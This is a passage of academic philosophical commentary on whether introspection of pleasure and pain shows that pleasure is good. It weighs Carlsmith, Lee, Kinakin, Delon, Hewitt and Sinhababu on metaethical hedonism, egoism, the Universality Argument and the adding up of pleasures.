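Some hedonists hope that the belief that pleasure is good escapes this objection, because we are acquainted with pleasure. Carlsmith has doubts about acquaintance, but for the sake of argument he grants it and the claim that all pleasures share a feeling. He then argues that acquaintance with a pleasure is awareness of how it feels, which is a descriptive matter. Non-naturalists themselves say that goodness is something further, so awareness of how the pleasure feels isn't awareness of its goodness. If the goodness vanished while the feeling stayed, the person in the bath would be aware of exactly the same things as before.

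Unlike non-naturalists, Hewitt could reply to Hare that people would notice if objective value vanished, because she thinks value is a quality of experience.

Sinhababu's comparison with brightness doesn't help non-naturalists either. Carlsmith explains that brightness is part of how the yellow of a lemon looks, so anyone acquainted with the yellow is acquainted with its brightness. Non-natural goodness isn't part of how pleasure feels, and acquaintance with an experience doesn't extend to all of its properties. A headache may be the third that month, or caused by a tumor, and nobody learns this by attending to how it feels. Sinhababu can keep the comparison because he identifies goodness with pleasure, but he then has to defend that identity.

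Carlsmith also imagines a hedonist trying to persuade a nihilist. The nihilist agrees that pleasure has a positive feel, that people confront this feel directly, and that they won't be wrong about it. The hedonist concludes that people won't be wrong that pleasure is good. But the nihilist has agreed only that pleasure *feels* good, as a description of the experience. The hedonist has moved from one sense of "good" to another without giving a reason.

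The nihilist clearly wins this exchange against a non-naturalist, who insists on the difference between the two senses, but has shown less against other opponents. Someone can coherently grant one claim and deny another even when the first guarantees the second, as when someone accepts a set of axioms but denies a theorem that follows from them.

### Stretching acquaintance to cover value

Non-naturalists could say we have another faculty, such as rational intuition, that detects non-natural goodness. But then acquaintance with pleasure doesn't explain how we know that pleasure is good, and people can use the same faculty to detect that Allan wronged Phoebe by forcing her into an experience machine. Carlsmith thinks non-naturalist hedonists should instead claim that introspection acquaints us with non-natural goodness itself.

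This is much harder to believe than that introspection acquaints us with what our experiences are like. It also gives up the idea that non-natural properties explain nothing, because the goodness of pleasure would help explain why people believe that pleasure is good. Some human beliefs would then have a source that scientists don't recognize, and most scientists think the physical world has only physical causes. The claim plausibly has empirical consequences too, since intelligent aliens with the same faculty should reach some of the same opinions about value. Anyone prepared to accept all this could as easily accept rational intuition, which at least gets some support from mathematics.

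Carlsmith complains that hedonists rarely explain how acquaintance with an experience could reveal its value. His colleague Bastian Stern had tried out several explanations on their behalf in an Oxford dissertation, *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value* (2016). Stern examines two forms of the claim that pleasure reveals its own goodness and rejects both, despite arguing that a pleasant experience is pleasant because the person having it experiences it as good.

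One form is modeled on naive realism, a theory of perception on which a person who sees a tree is in direct contact with the tree itself. Similarly, having a pleasure would put a person in contact with its value. The other form starts from an account of how acquaintance justifies ordinary introspective beliefs, such as the belief that one's visual experience is yellowish, and extends it to beliefs about value. Stern works out what seems the most appealing account of this kind and concludes that it should not be extended. So even if every pleasure seems good to the person having it, as Sidgwick also thought, people may have no especially secure evidence that it is good.

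In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Stern also explains why anyone would want the non-naturalist version. Stern cares deeply about whether pleasure is good in the way it strikes us as good. If "good" merely picked out whatever property causes people to use the word, Stern would see no particular reason to promote it. Naturalists can easily explain how we know about value, but they may have trouble explaining why we should care about the property they identify.

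### The mystery view

Carlsmith sees something right in connecting value with consciousness. Philosophers who think consciousness isn't physical face a problem much like the non-naturalist's. When a person says "I am conscious," physical causes in the brain and nerves move the mouth. If consciousness isn't among those causes, the person would apparently have said the same thing without it. Saying "pleasure is good" raises the same problem if goodness is outside the physical world.

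The simplest response is that both consciousness and value are part of the physical world. Carlsmith thinks this is probably right, but he finds it much harder to accept about consciousness, because it can lead to the conclusion that nobody is conscious in the way they think they are. If non-physical consciousness somehow explains what people say about it, then perhaps value can explain what people say about value too, although nobody knows how. He calls this the *mystery view* and treats it as his main alternative to a more reductive theory.

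The mystery view gives little support to hedonism. Its supporters argue, citing mathematics as well as consciousness, that we might know things even when we can't say how. But this reasoning defends Wendell's belief that Allan acted wrongly as much as his belief that his bath is good.

Carlsmith also warns against expecting two mysteries to have the same solution. Some people hope quantum mechanics will explain consciousness, apparently because both are baffling, but it is no clearer why quantum processes should feel like anything than why other physical processes should. Similarly, even if experience is very different from matter, it may be just as different from value.

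### Entailment without identity

Lee avoids Carlsmith's objection to non-naturalism by holding that value facts about experiences are natural facts, but doesn't define goodness as pleasure. According to *metaethical experientialism*, facts about what experiences are like explain facts about which experiences are good or bad. Lee uses "explain" to mean a combination of two relations.

The first is *epistemic entailment*. Someone who knows what a burn feels like and has the concept of badness can know, without further evidence, that the burn is bad, though they may never draw the conclusion. The second is *metaphysical entailment*. The way the burn feels makes it bad.

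Neither relation is identity. Lee compares them to the way facts about tiny particles settle facts about large objects. The arrangement of the particles in a kitchen settles whether there is a table in it, but being a table isn't the same as being any one arrangement of particles, since tables can be made of oak or steel. In the same way, the feel of a burn may settle that the burn is bad, even though badness isn't a feeling and other things may be bad for other reasons. The view is therefore compatible with Moore's observation that "is pain bad?" seems to be a real question. It is a real question, and people can answer it from their own experience of pain.

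Lee mainly defends the weaker claim that *some* facts about how experiences feel entail *some* facts about their value, because a single exception would refute a universal principle.

The case starts with the skillet example. But Lee, following Thomas Nagel, aims only to remove obstacles to admitting something obvious, so most of the case is replies to objections.

### Lee's replies

One objection is that "this is bad" follows from "this is painful" only if we add the premise that whatever is painful is bad. Since that premise is about value, the conclusion doesn't follow from description alone. Lee answers that any inference from one predicate to another needs a linking premise. Logic alone doesn't take us from "the ball is scarlet" to "the ball is red" either, and nobody thinks there is a deep gap between being scarlet and being red. So the need for an extra premise can't be what makes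 the gap between description and value special.

Another objection is that feeling bad differs from being bad, just as looking red differs from being red. Lee returns to the demon who makes someone hallucinate all their life. On finding out, the victim would stop believing that the tomatoes had been real, but would hardly conclude that nothing bad had happened whenever they were in pain. This is a good reason to deny that pain is merely a sign of some other bad thing. But it would not persuade a nihilist, who thinks the victim's toothaches were unpleasant but not bad, whether or not there was a demon.

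A critic might also say that "pain is bad" is *analytic*, or true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried." Then "pain" would already be an evaluative word, and the inference from pain to badness would be no exception to the principle. Lee applies the usual tests. Denying an analytic sentence sounds like nonsense, asserting it sounds uninformative, and swapping synonyms can turn it into a truth of logic, as when "bachelors are unmarried" becomes "unmarried men are unmarried." "Pain is bad" fails all three tests. Moreover, if it were analytic, nihilists would have to deny that anyone is ever in pain, and they don't.

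Nihilists pose a problem for Lee too. They know how pain feels, understand the words "pain" and "bad", and don't contradict any definition when they deny that pain is bad. Yet if Lee is right, they are in a position to know that it is bad. Lee replies that philosophers often talk themselves out of things they are in a position to know. For example, skeptics deny that people know they have hands, and some metaphysicians deny that there are tables.

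An objection closer to Carlsmith's is that facts about how experiences feel can entail only other facts about how experiences feel. Lee gives a clever counterexample. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and we can represent all such resemblances between color experiences as distances in a geometrical space. The geometry isn't about experiences, since the same shape could represent something else. So facts about how colors look also entail purely structural facts.

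The example refutes the general claim, but there is still reason to worry about the case of value. We get the geometry by describing the relations among color experiences and leaving out what the colors are like. Badness seems to be something extra, which we can't reach by leaving things out.

Lee answers evolutionary debunking by claiming that nobody can conceive of a pain that feels exactly like a burn but isn't bad. That claim follows directly from the thesis, so it gives the thesis no independent support.

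### The hedonic invert

Lee gives one positive argument, which involves a *hedonic invert*, someone who has the same experiences as other people in the same circumstances. A hot skillet hurts the invert exactly as much as it hurts anyone else, but the invert concludes from the pain that the pain is good.

Lee asks why the invert seems to have made a mistake in reasoning that people with other appalling moral opinions, such as that killing for fun is permissible, need not have made. This is easy to explain if knowing how pain feels is enough to justify believing that it is bad. The invert then has excellent evidence that the burn is bad and draws the opposite conclusion from that evidence, like someone who looks at a full glass and infers from how it looks that it is empty. People who approve of killing for fun have no comparable evidence that it is wrong.

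Even those who reject Lee's thesis have to explain this, but an antirealist can. If Lee is right that nobody could have the total experience of torture and like it, the invert must be desperate for the pain to stop while believing that it is good. If value also depends on what people care about, as Sharon Street thinks, the invert is wrong about how much they hate the pain, which is plain to everyone.

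The invert's view is also more extreme than that of the people who actually dispute that pain is bad. Someone might burn a hand, hate the feeling, and afterward have no opinion on whether anything bad happened, beyond the fact that they hated it. On Lee's view, this person has overlooked something obvious. But they don't seem confused in the way the invert does, and may just seem cautious. So the invert is good evidence that knowing how pain feels rules out thinking it good, but weaker evidence that it requires thinking it bad.

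### Whether this answers Carlsmith

Carlsmith thinks his objection applies whether goodness accompanies pleasure or is identical to it. Either way, he argues, we need a reason to believe in the connection, and being acquainted with the pleasantness of pleasure doesn't give us one. Lee proposes a different connection, entailment, but we can still ask what reason we have to believe in it.

Lee replies that we can reasonably believe that one set of facts entails another without knowing why, as most people do with facts about particles and facts about tables. This is true, but we have better grounds for the belief about tables. Physicists can explain a good deal about how the behavior of particles produces rigid, solid objects. The few philosophers who still deny that there are tables agree that there are particles arranged in the shape of a table, and they may disagree with everyone else only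 about words. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how the way a burn feels makes it bad. So Lee has mostly restated the disputed step, though in a form that doesn't depend on a definition.

Still, Carlsmith is partly asking for an argument that a person with a burn doesn't need. A child can know that there is a table in the kitchen without knowing that facts about particles make this true. If Lee is right, someone can likewise know that a burn is bad without accepting metaethical experientialism or any other theory. Wendell wanted an argument that would justify keeping his belief about the bath while giving up his belief about Phoebe. He may know that the bath is good even if there is no such argument.

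So it is reasonable to be more confident that a burn is bad than that facts about value never follow from descriptions. Philosophers mostly defend this principle with examples about what people ought to do, and Lee is right that such examples are weak support for applying it to experiences. But it doesn't follow that we know the burn is bad *through* how it feels.

Wendell could also claim that anyone who fully understood what Allan did to Phoebe would be in a position to know that it was wrong. Lee could reply that an intelligent person can understand it fully and disagree, and Allan, who had been reading philosophy, may be such a person. The belief about the burn does have a modest advantage, because it is harder to find someone who endorses the burn, but the advantage is much smaller than a hedonist who dismisses Wendell's belief would like.

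### Why Lee's thesis doesn't lead to hedonism

Even if how an experience feels entails its value, that doesn't settle whether anything besides pleasure is good. Lee points out that the thesis is also compatible with some experiences being good without being pleasant, or with pain being bad partly because of how it feels and partly because people dislike it.

Hedonists tend to assume that if we can't know about other values the way we know about pain, there are no other values. Lee traces this to an assumption that one theory must be true of the whole of ethics, and proposes *metaethical pluralism*, on which different theories may be true of different parts. Lee is especially attracted to a combination on which pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, while some other things are valuable because people value them. On this view, Phoebe's physics may be worth doing because it matters to her,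 but the agony of a burn would be bad even if it mattered to no one.

Pluralism is a problem for Sinhababu in particular. If the value of friendship depends on the people who value it, a hermit and a sociable person can value it differently without either being wrong, so their disagreement isn't evidence of error. To get from Lee's thesis to hedonism, Sinhababu would need an argument that other values can't depend on attitudes.

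Lee also takes no position on whether the badness of a pain gives anyone a reason to prevent it. Someone could therefore agree that the burn is bad and still ask, as Stern does, why this kind of badness should matter to them. The question sounds perverse when the burn is one's own, but less so when it is a stranger's.

### Introspecting that an intention is wrong

Lee is sympathetic to the idea that we can introspect value, but most philosophers think we can introspect only mental properties. Kinakin (2024), in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*, goes further than Lee and argues that we can introspect some normative facts, such as the badness of a migraine and even the wrongness of an intention. Kinakin hopes this will explain how moral beliefs can be justified without inference or a special faculty of rational intuition.

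Kinakin thinks we introspect the value of our own mental states, and doesn't claim that experiences reveal value in the outside world. Watching an autumn sunrise may reveal that the sunrise is beautiful, but the experience of watching it is also good, because it is pleasant. Part of the evidence that we introspect this second kind of value is how people respond to pain. Someone with a migraine goes to the medicine cabinet to get rid of the experience itself, and Kinakin thinks the most natural explanation is that they are aware of its badness and respond to it. There would be no point in supposing that they first have an emotion about the migraine or apply a general truth to it.

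This evidence fits too many theories, because a person who merely disliked the migraine, and had no awareness of its badness, would also go to the medicine cabinet.

To extend the claim beyond pain, Kinakin describes Susan, who sometimes lies to her mother about having cleaned her room. After Susan takes an ethics class, her mother asks again. Susan forms the usual intention to lie, is suddenly struck by its wrongness, and tells the truth. Kinakin thinks any account of this should explain why the wrongness strikes her immediately, why it feels like a demand on her, and why it feels stronger than what she would feel on watching her sister tell the same lie. If Susan introspects the wrongness, that would explain all three, because she has direct access to her own intentions but not to her sister's.

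One might say instead that Susan quickly and unconsciously infers from general principles she learned in class that her intention is wrong. Kinakin replies that the experience seems too immediate to involve an inference, and that a belief can depend on what someone learned earlier without being inferred from it. The second point is correct, since a trained birdwatcher can see that a bird is a wren without inferring it from what she was taught.

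But the birdwatcher's training is valuable only because the field guide was right about wrens. If Susan had taken a different class, whose teacher praised small deceptions as a way for young people to assert their independence, the same intention might have struck her just as immediately as admirable. We can't learn from her experience which teacher was right. The difference between her own lie and Bethany's is also what we would expect if she were simply feeling guilty, since people feel guilty mostly about what they do themselves.

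If Kinakin is right that people can introspect the wrongness of an intention to lie, introspection reveals more than the value of pleasure and displeasure, and hedonism loses its main support. Hedonists can reply that Susan's class taught her what to see, whereas people find pain bad without being taught. But this reply is risky, because an antirealist will say that natural selection shaped everyone's response to pain just as the class shaped what Susan saw.

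### Whether we know how pain feels

Some philosophers doubt that we know our own experiences well enough to learn about value from them. Delon argues in *Strangers to ourselves* that we can't know whether suffering is really bad in itself because, as Friedrich Nietzsche put it, we necessarily remain strangers to ourselves.

The argument starts by debunking the belief that pain is bad, and hedonists can reply in two ways without claiming that this belief is a by-product of reliable introspection. First, Ben Bramble, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains our aversion to pain, which even animals without beliefs have. The aversion is enough to make creatures avoid injury, so the belief wasn't needed for that. Delon replies, drawing on François Jaquet, that the aversion could still have shaped the belief, and that masochists and ascetics don't always avoid pain.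 Second, hedonists can say that we form the belief by noticing something in pain that is worth avoiding, but then they must be able to trust what we notice.

Delon doubts this partly because of Schwitzgebel's findings on people's mistakes in describing their own experience. Sinhababu's induction requires beliefs about brightness and about pleasure to come from a single process, but they may not if introspection is a mixture of many cognitive processes, as this account holds. The passages from Nietzsche are less helpful because many of them concern people's ignorance of why they act. Someone who is wrong about why they quit a job can still be right that their tooth hurts.

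Delon also draws on Nietzsche for an account of how suffering can be good. On this interpretation, suffering is valuable to the extent that it fits into an aesthetically compelling story of achievement through overcoming resistance. Its value would then depend on what came later, so nobody could judge it from the feeling alone. A composer's illness might be valuable because of the symphony that came out of it, while an identical illness in someone who died the next week would have no such value.

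Derek Parfit, the main target of the paper, could say that suffering contributes to such stories only because it is bad. Delon thinks instead that it contributes because, as a feeling of resistance, it tends to stimulate feelings of power. Parfit's explanation seems better. If the composer had felt no worse than usual, there would have been much less to overcome, and few people would choose the illness for the composer if the symphony could have been written without it. Hedonists and Lee claim only that pain is bad as far as it goes, so every hour of the composer's pain can be bad even if the composer's life is better as a whole.

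Lee counts Delon among the few dissenters from the view that pain is bad because of how it feels, and replies that metaethical experientialism isn't about introspection, so it could be true even if people were often wrong about how their experiences feel. The reply is fair, but it defends experientialism better than it defends the claim that introspection gives us knowledge of value, because someone who misjudges how an experience feels will misjudge its value too.

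François Kammerer raises a deeper doubt. *Illusionists* believe that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer asks what they can say about the badness of pain, which people naturally connect with how pain feels. If there are no facts about how pain feels, in the ordinary sense, such facts can't entail that pain is bad. Lee thinks illusionism is obviously false. But in a later exchange with Leonard Dung, Kammerer assumes only that our minds are material and that introspection mischaracterizes our experiences, and concludes that phenomenal consciousness probably lacks the special importance people give it.

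The second assumption is much stronger than the claim that introspection sometimes fails, and many materialists reject it. Anyone who believes that pain is bad *because* of how it feels relies on introspection's account of the feeling, so if that account is false, they lose their reason for the belief. A mistake about the nature of fire doesn't have the same effect on the belief that fire is hot, because people who thought that fire was an element could feel its heat without relying on that theory.

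Illusionists could find another reason to think pain is bad, and Kammerer suggests they would probably do best to adapt theories like Heathwood's, on which pain is bad because people want it to stop. The pain of a burn would still be bad on such a theory, but the burned person would have to learn this from what they want rather than from how it feels.

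## From one's own pleasure to everyone's

Someone who attends to the pain of a burn and learns that it is bad has learned about one experience, while they are having it. Hedonists want to conclude that anyone's pain is bad at any time and that everyone has some reason to care about it. Introspection can't establish that, so they need another argument.

### Exactly similar experiences

Sinhababu returns to the lemon example. Someone who notices that their experience of a lemon is bright, and imagines another person having exactly the same experience, has to suppose that the other experience would be bright too, because experiences that are exactly alike have the same intrinsic properties. So if a person's pleasure is good in itself, an exactly similar pleasure is good whether a stranger has it today or the same person has it next year. In the later essay, Sinhababu extends this to animals.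 It may be hard to find out whether a fish feels pleasure, but if it does, its pleasure is good.

This reasoning seems right if goodness is an intrinsic property of pleasure, but it doesn't refute egoism. An egoist can agree that a stranger's toothache is as awful as their own and still say that each person has a reason to prevent only their own. Whose toothache it is isn't one of its intrinsic properties, so two toothaches can feel the same and still differ in whose they are. Similarly, the owners of two identical houses with identical leaks may each have a reason to mend only their own.

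A value is *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone a reason to promote it, and *agent-relative* if it gives only certain people a reason to do so. Nagel (1986), in *Pleasure and Pain*, argues that the badness of pain is agent-neutral. He claims that someone who considers a pain from a detached standpoint, without regard to whose it is, can't reasonably refuse to endorse the sufferer's verdict on it. Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, replies that the equal awfulness of everyone's pain doesn't show that the awfulness is agent-neutral. This seems correct, because a detached observer could endorse the verdict "this is terrible for her, and she has every reason to stop it" without concluding that anyone else has a reason to help.

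### Hewitt's case against egoism

Hewitt thinks that pain itself feels agent-neutral. In her view, people in pain feel that it ought not to be happening, so that anyone who could help ought to, other things being equal, and not merely that they themselves have a reason to get rid of it. She concedes that introspection won't settle the question, because people may find in their experience what their theories have led them to expect. A child with an earache wants somebody to help, but it is hard to tell whether the child also feels that other people have a reason to.

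She adds that the feeling of badness doesn't refer to any particular person or action. Babies feel pain long before they have the idea of doing something about it. People connect the feeling with action later, when they learn what causes and prevents it. Whatever prevents a bad thing is good as a means, so if a nurse and a patient can both easily reach the morphine, they have equal reason to reach for it. But the feeling doesn't refer to everyone else either. Hewitt can answer that the feeling is one of *ought-not-to-be*, with no "for whom" attached. That description assumes that badness is a felt quality, which an egoist has no more reason to accept than Wendell had.

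Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty. He thought people have reasons to do only what they could decide on by reasoning soundly from the desires, loyalties and projects they already have. Someone completely indifferent to strangers might then have no reason to help them. Hewitt replies that moral realists already reject this view. When she says the indifferent person has a reason to help, she means that things would be better if they did, a meaning Williams himself suggested. This makes her claim clear but also easier for an egoist to accept, since the egoist can agree that things would be better and still ask why that should matter more than their own comfort.

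Hewitt's best argument concerns what makes a future pain *one's own*. She borrows a case from Derek Parfit, who imagined surgeons replacing his cells, a few at a time, with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty, until none of his own were left. The patient is Parfit at the start and not at the end, but there is no plausible point at which he stops being Parfit. Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, which come in degrees.

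An egoist who accepts this has two options. One is to say that replacing some particular cell would suddenly make the patient's later pain irrelevant to what Parfit has reason to do before the operation, which is incredible. The other is to say that the weaker Parfit's connection to the patient, the less reason the pain gives him to act. Hewitt thinks this is as arbitrary as caring more about a future pain the more closely the sufferer's shirt will match the one you are wearing now.

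The comparison with shirts is too quick. Many people feel less concerned about themselves at ninety than about themselves next week, and they might explain this by pointing to memories and plans, which seem more important than shirts. Hewitt answers that the badness is inside the feeling, so nothing outside the feeling can affect who has a reason to prevent it. This again depends on her account of badness. Still, Parfit's cases weaken egoism, because much of its appeal comes from the thought that each person is a separate thing that either will or won't be there to feel the pain.

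### Caring only about the present moment

An egoist can also avoid Parfit's cases by no longer relying on persons who last over time. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, notes that hedonism could lead to "person-moment" egoism, on which a person at any moment should aim only at pleasure in that moment. An egoist of this kind doesn't have to say at what point Parfit becomes Garbo. The view also fits what people can introspect, since they can't introspect tomorrow's headache any more than a stranger's.

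Person-moment egoism is consistent, but it gives people almost no reason to do anything. Someone who takes an aspirin does it for a person who will exist in twenty minutes, and on this view they have no reason to care about that person's headache. So hardly anyone will want to live by it.

The inference from one's own pain to a stranger's is useful as a challenge to ordinary egoists, who think they have reason to prevent their own pain tomorrow. They can't introspect that pain. If they believe it will be bad because it will feel like the pain they have now, they have the same evidence that a stranger's pain is bad. They can still say that only their own pains give them reasons, but they must then defend the special importance of personal identity, which Parfit's cases make harder. A hedonist who extends concern to strangers is therefore no less justified than an egoist who extends it to next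 year, although neither has learned by introspection how far to extend it.

### Why Sinhababu thinks the value is moral

The word "good" has several senses, and only one of them is moral. A good knife does its job well, and *Macbeth* is a good play. A pleasure could have merely *prudential* value, which means being good for the person who has it. An egoist would accept that, so Sinhababu has to show that introspection reveals moral value.

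The argument gets from one's own pleasure to everyone's through a theory of moral concepts, on which emotions such as hope and horror represent events as good or bad, much as color experiences represent things as colored. Calling an event good means that hope and delight represent it objectively, and calling it bad means the same of horror and sorrow. Guilt and indignation represent actions as wrong, and admiration represents character traits as virtues.

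Sinhababu uses empathy to explain how a feeling could represent something accurately. Your sadness for a friend represents her feelings correctly if she is sad and misrepresents them if she is happy. He proposes that moral feelings are likewise accurate when they share the hedonic tone of what they are about. Since hope is pleasant, it accurately represents pleasure. Whatever hope accurately represents is morally good, so pleasure is morally good. The paper states this view without defending it.

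If this is how people know that pleasure has moral value, introspection contributes less than the comparison with the lemon suggested. A person in a hot bath can notice by introspection that the bath is pleasant and that hope is too, but not that moral feelings represent things by resembling them, or that "good" means what hope represents. Sinhababu needs separate arguments for these philosophical theories.

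Sinhababu's theory also changes the dispute with the egoist, because it doesn't make reasons for action part of moral concepts. In his later work, he treats people's reasons as depending on their desires, so a person who cares only about their own comfort may have no reason to help a stranger in agony, even though the agony is morally bad. His argument refutes egoism about what is good, but not egoism about what people have reason to do. Hewitt's conclusion is stronger, since she thinks even the most selfish person has a reason to help.

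### The Universality Argument

Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, develops the theory of moral feelings into an argument that doesn't rely on disagreement or on the track record of introspection. It has three premises:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please all possible moral perceivers.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
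3. Something makes pleasure accurate for all possible moral perceivers if and only if it is pleasure.

It follows that something is good if and only if it is pleasure. Sinhababu defines a *moral perceiver* as any being, hobbits included, that can feel pleased or displeased and takes those feelings to be about objective features of the world.

Unlike Rawlette, Sinhababu doesn't define goodness as pleasure in the first premise. On his account, "Famine is good" means that famine should please everyone, which is false but not nonsense. So he can agree with Moore that no definition settles what is good.

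Most moral philosophers would object that morality is about what people should *do*. Sinhababu answers that moral beliefs don't by themselves move anyone to act, since people waste time while believing they ought to be doing something important. He adds that feelings, by contrast, constantly produce moral beliefs. But a belief can be about something it doesn't cause. The belief that it will rain is about rain, and the belief that one ought to visit one's mother may be about visiting her, even if one stays at home.

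In the second premise, "should" concerns whether a feeling corresponds to its object. A person who looks at a triangle and sees a trapezoid isn't seeing as they should. Similarly, Sinhababu thinks, a person who delights in a famine isn't feeling as they should, because their delight doesn't correspond to the famine. A feeling can also be as it should be in other ways. A surgeon looking at a terrible wound should probably feel calm, but that is because calm is useful. Sinhababu can say that it is useful in the way that a comforting falsehood can be useful without being true.

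A non-naturalist will say that this "should" is a basic normative fact and not a kind of accuracy. Sinhababu compares the non-naturalist to an alchemist who treats water as a basic element. Reducing water to H₂O was surprising but worthwhile because it explained so much. However, the chemistry of water explained things that anyone could observe, such as water being liquid at room temperature. Reducing "should" to accuracy explains only why people should have certain feelings, and the non-naturalist disputes whether those are the right feelings.

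According to the third premise, a feeling is accurate when it is the same in quality as its object. Suppose several people hear on the radio that a war has broken out. One is horrified. Horror is unpleasant, and so is the suffering the war will cause, so the horror is accurate. An arms dealer is delighted. Delight is pleasant, so it misrepresents the war. The same standard applies to listeners on other planets, whatever their customs. By the second premise, they should all be displeased, which is what it means for something to be bad under the first premise, applied to displeasure. The war is bad because it leads to suffering, which is bad in itself. Sinhababu accepts that if some unusual war increased the balance of pleasure over displeasure, delight would be accurate and horror would not.

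### Whether hope has to resemble what it represents

Sinhababu gives several examples of accuracy by resemblance. An accurate picture looks like its subject, an accurate quotation has the same words as the original, and "vroom" is a better imitation of a car than "oink". He thinks seeing shapes works the same way, since a person who sees a square accurately has a square in their visual field.

The obvious objection is that many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. An experience of red isn't red, and fear of a wasp can be accurate without having a sting. It is unclear why hope should be more like a picture than like either of these.

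Sinhababu answers that color doesn't have to be universal the way morality does. Suppose lemons look yellow to us and purple to aliens whose color experiences are the reverse of ours. A natural theory of color says that an experience is accurate when its normal cause is present. On this theory, we and the aliens both see lemons accurately, and we don't disagree. But if the aliens say that famine is good, we do disagree with them, and at least one side is wrong. The aliens' hope for famine would be accurate if hope represented whatever normally causes it, or if each culture set its own standard. Sameness of quality gives everyone the same standard, and Sinhababu thinks it may be the only natural relation that does.

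This is an argument by elimination, and it assumes that some natural standard applies to every possible moral perceiver. Sinhababu grants that one can coherently deny this, as error theorists do when they say that all moral claims are false. A universal standard can also come from shared content. If a basket contains seven apples, the belief that it contains seven is true for any possible believer, because everyone's belief has the same content, and the belief is nothing like a basket or an apple. If hope represents an event as worth wanting, say, everyone's hope could be accurate or not depending on the same facts, without resembling them. Sinhababu would have to show that no natural account of that content could work.

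Even if accuracy is resemblance, we need to know in which respects a feeling should resemble its object. Hope is pleasant, but it is also uncertain and directed at the future. The thing most like one person's hope is another person's hope, and a hot bath is much less like it. We know that a picture should resemble its object in looks because people use pictures to show how things look. We have no comparable reason to think that only the pleasantness of hope counts. If we choose pleasantness, hedonism follows, but the choice needs as much defense as hedonism does.

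Sinhababu considers a simpler standard on which each feeling is accurate only about itself, which is close to person-moment egoism. He rejects this standard because it gives different perceivers different objects. That is a fair reason if we are asking about morality, which by the first premise concerns what should please everyone, but an egoist who never claimed to be describing morality can ignore it.

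Most people would say the standard also gives the wrong result about Wendell. He is horrified that Allan has imprisoned Phoebe in an experience machine, but Phoebe feels wonderful, so by that standard his horror is inaccurate unless some other unpleasantness explains it. Sinhababu answers such objections with the argument from disagreement, which discredits the belief that anything besides pleasure is good. So the Universality Argument depends on the argument from disagreement more than it first appears to. A reader who doubts that disagreement discredits Wendell's conviction can treat the conviction as evidence that accuracy isn't sameness of quality.

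### Adding up

A war that injures a million people contains far more suffering than anyone who hears about it could feel. If horror is accurate only when it matches the total, nobody's horror comes close. If it has to match a typical victim's suffering, the same horror is accurate for a war with a thousand victims as for one with a million. Sinhababu says that everyone should hope more intensely for better outcomes, and derives a utilitarian ranking of actions from this. But even if everyone's pleasure has the same quality, it doesn't follow that a better outcome is one with a larger *sum* of pleasure, so that claim needs a separate argument.

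Introspection doesn't supply the quantities to be added. People seem able to tell by introspection that one pleasure is stronger than another, but rarely how many times stronger, and the ratio often determines which pleasure is greater overall. Suppose one pleasure lasts an hour and a weaker one lasts three. If the first is twice as intense, the weaker one contains more pleasure in total, by three units to two. If the first is ten times as intense, it contains more, by ten units to three. Hewitt grants that people can't reliably tell these cases apart by introspection. To compare a past pleasure with a present one, a person has to remember the first without distorting it and attend to the second without changing it. Duration is no easier to judge, because an hour of toothache is never present all at once.

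Hewitt insists that there is still a fact about how intense each feeling was, since having an experience and judging it are different abilities. This is plausible, but she recommends that people compare even their own pleasures using ratings, behavior and brain activity. So introspection may be how people know that pleasure is good, but on her view it isn't the best way to find out how much good there is.

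Hewitt argues that if we had the quantities, we should simply add them, subtracting the bad from the good, because the value of an experience is a concrete part of the world. If there is a penny at each corner of a table, there are four pennies, and nobody would count the last one as half a penny. In the same way, four people's equal pleasures are worth four times as much as one person's.

Parfit resisted adding up everyone's pleasure because of what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people each have a hundred more units of pleasure than displeasure in their lives, the total is one trillion. If two trillion people each have one more unit of pleasure than displeasure, the total is two trillion. Adding therefore implies that the second world is better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit considered the possibility that extra happiness adds less and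 less to a world's value after a certain point.

Hewitt replies that only things valuable as a means to something else can lose value in this way. A fifth slice of pizza is worth less than the first because the eater is no longer hungry. If pleasure is good just because of how it feels, its value can't depend on how many other people are enjoying themselves. She adds that in practice nobody will ever have to choose the second world, because keeping so many people alive would use up resources that could make fewer people much happier.

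The reply about pizza is good, and it supports the claim that one more pleasure always makes a world better if nothing else changes. But it doesn't establish that we should add up the values of different experiences. If you pour two cups of water at forty degrees into a jug, the water won't be at eighty degrees, even though each cup's temperature was independent of the other's. Temperatures don't add up, though amounts of heat do. So the fact that each experience's value is independent of the others doesn't settle whether those values add up.

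Some rules also count every pleasure without adding them up. One such rule is to prefer the world with less agony, and to consider mild pleasures only when the agony is equal. Under this rule, each mild pleasure counts for something, and counts the same in every world, but no number of them can make up for an hour of torture. Hewitt can reply that if feelings vary smoothly from agony to mild discomfort, the rule must draw a sharp line between two pains that hardly differ. This is a real difficulty for the rule, but it concerns which comparisons are reasonable, and nobody can check the answer by feeling it. Someone who has had both a toothache and a holiday can at least compare them, but nobody feels both when one person has the toothache and another has the holiday.

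This is close to John Rawls's and Nagel's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly accept pain now for greater pleasure later, but imposing the pain on one person so that another can have the pleasure is different. Hewitt thinks the difference matters only when it changes how people feel, as when a person looks forward to their own reward. If a doctor can relieve either a patient who has suffered for years or one who fell ill this morning, Hewitt sees no reason to prefer the first unless the relief would be greater or have better effects. She says that a preference for equality would need a further moral principle, and that her theory contains none.

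Sinhababu thinks a state of affairs is by definition better insofar as it contains more goodness. He allows that this leaves room for other considerations, such as duties that outweigh good consequences, but he uses the argument from disagreement to dismiss them. This leads him to utilitarianism on a very large scale. In one example, future astronauts cover lifeless planets with plants engineered to feel intense pleasure, and he thinks everyone should hope they succeed.

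But the argument from disagreement only gives us reason to doubt that fairness matters, while adding up pleasures regardless of who has them requires believing that it doesn't. Simplicity might favor this belief, but people don't arrive at it by attending to pleasure.

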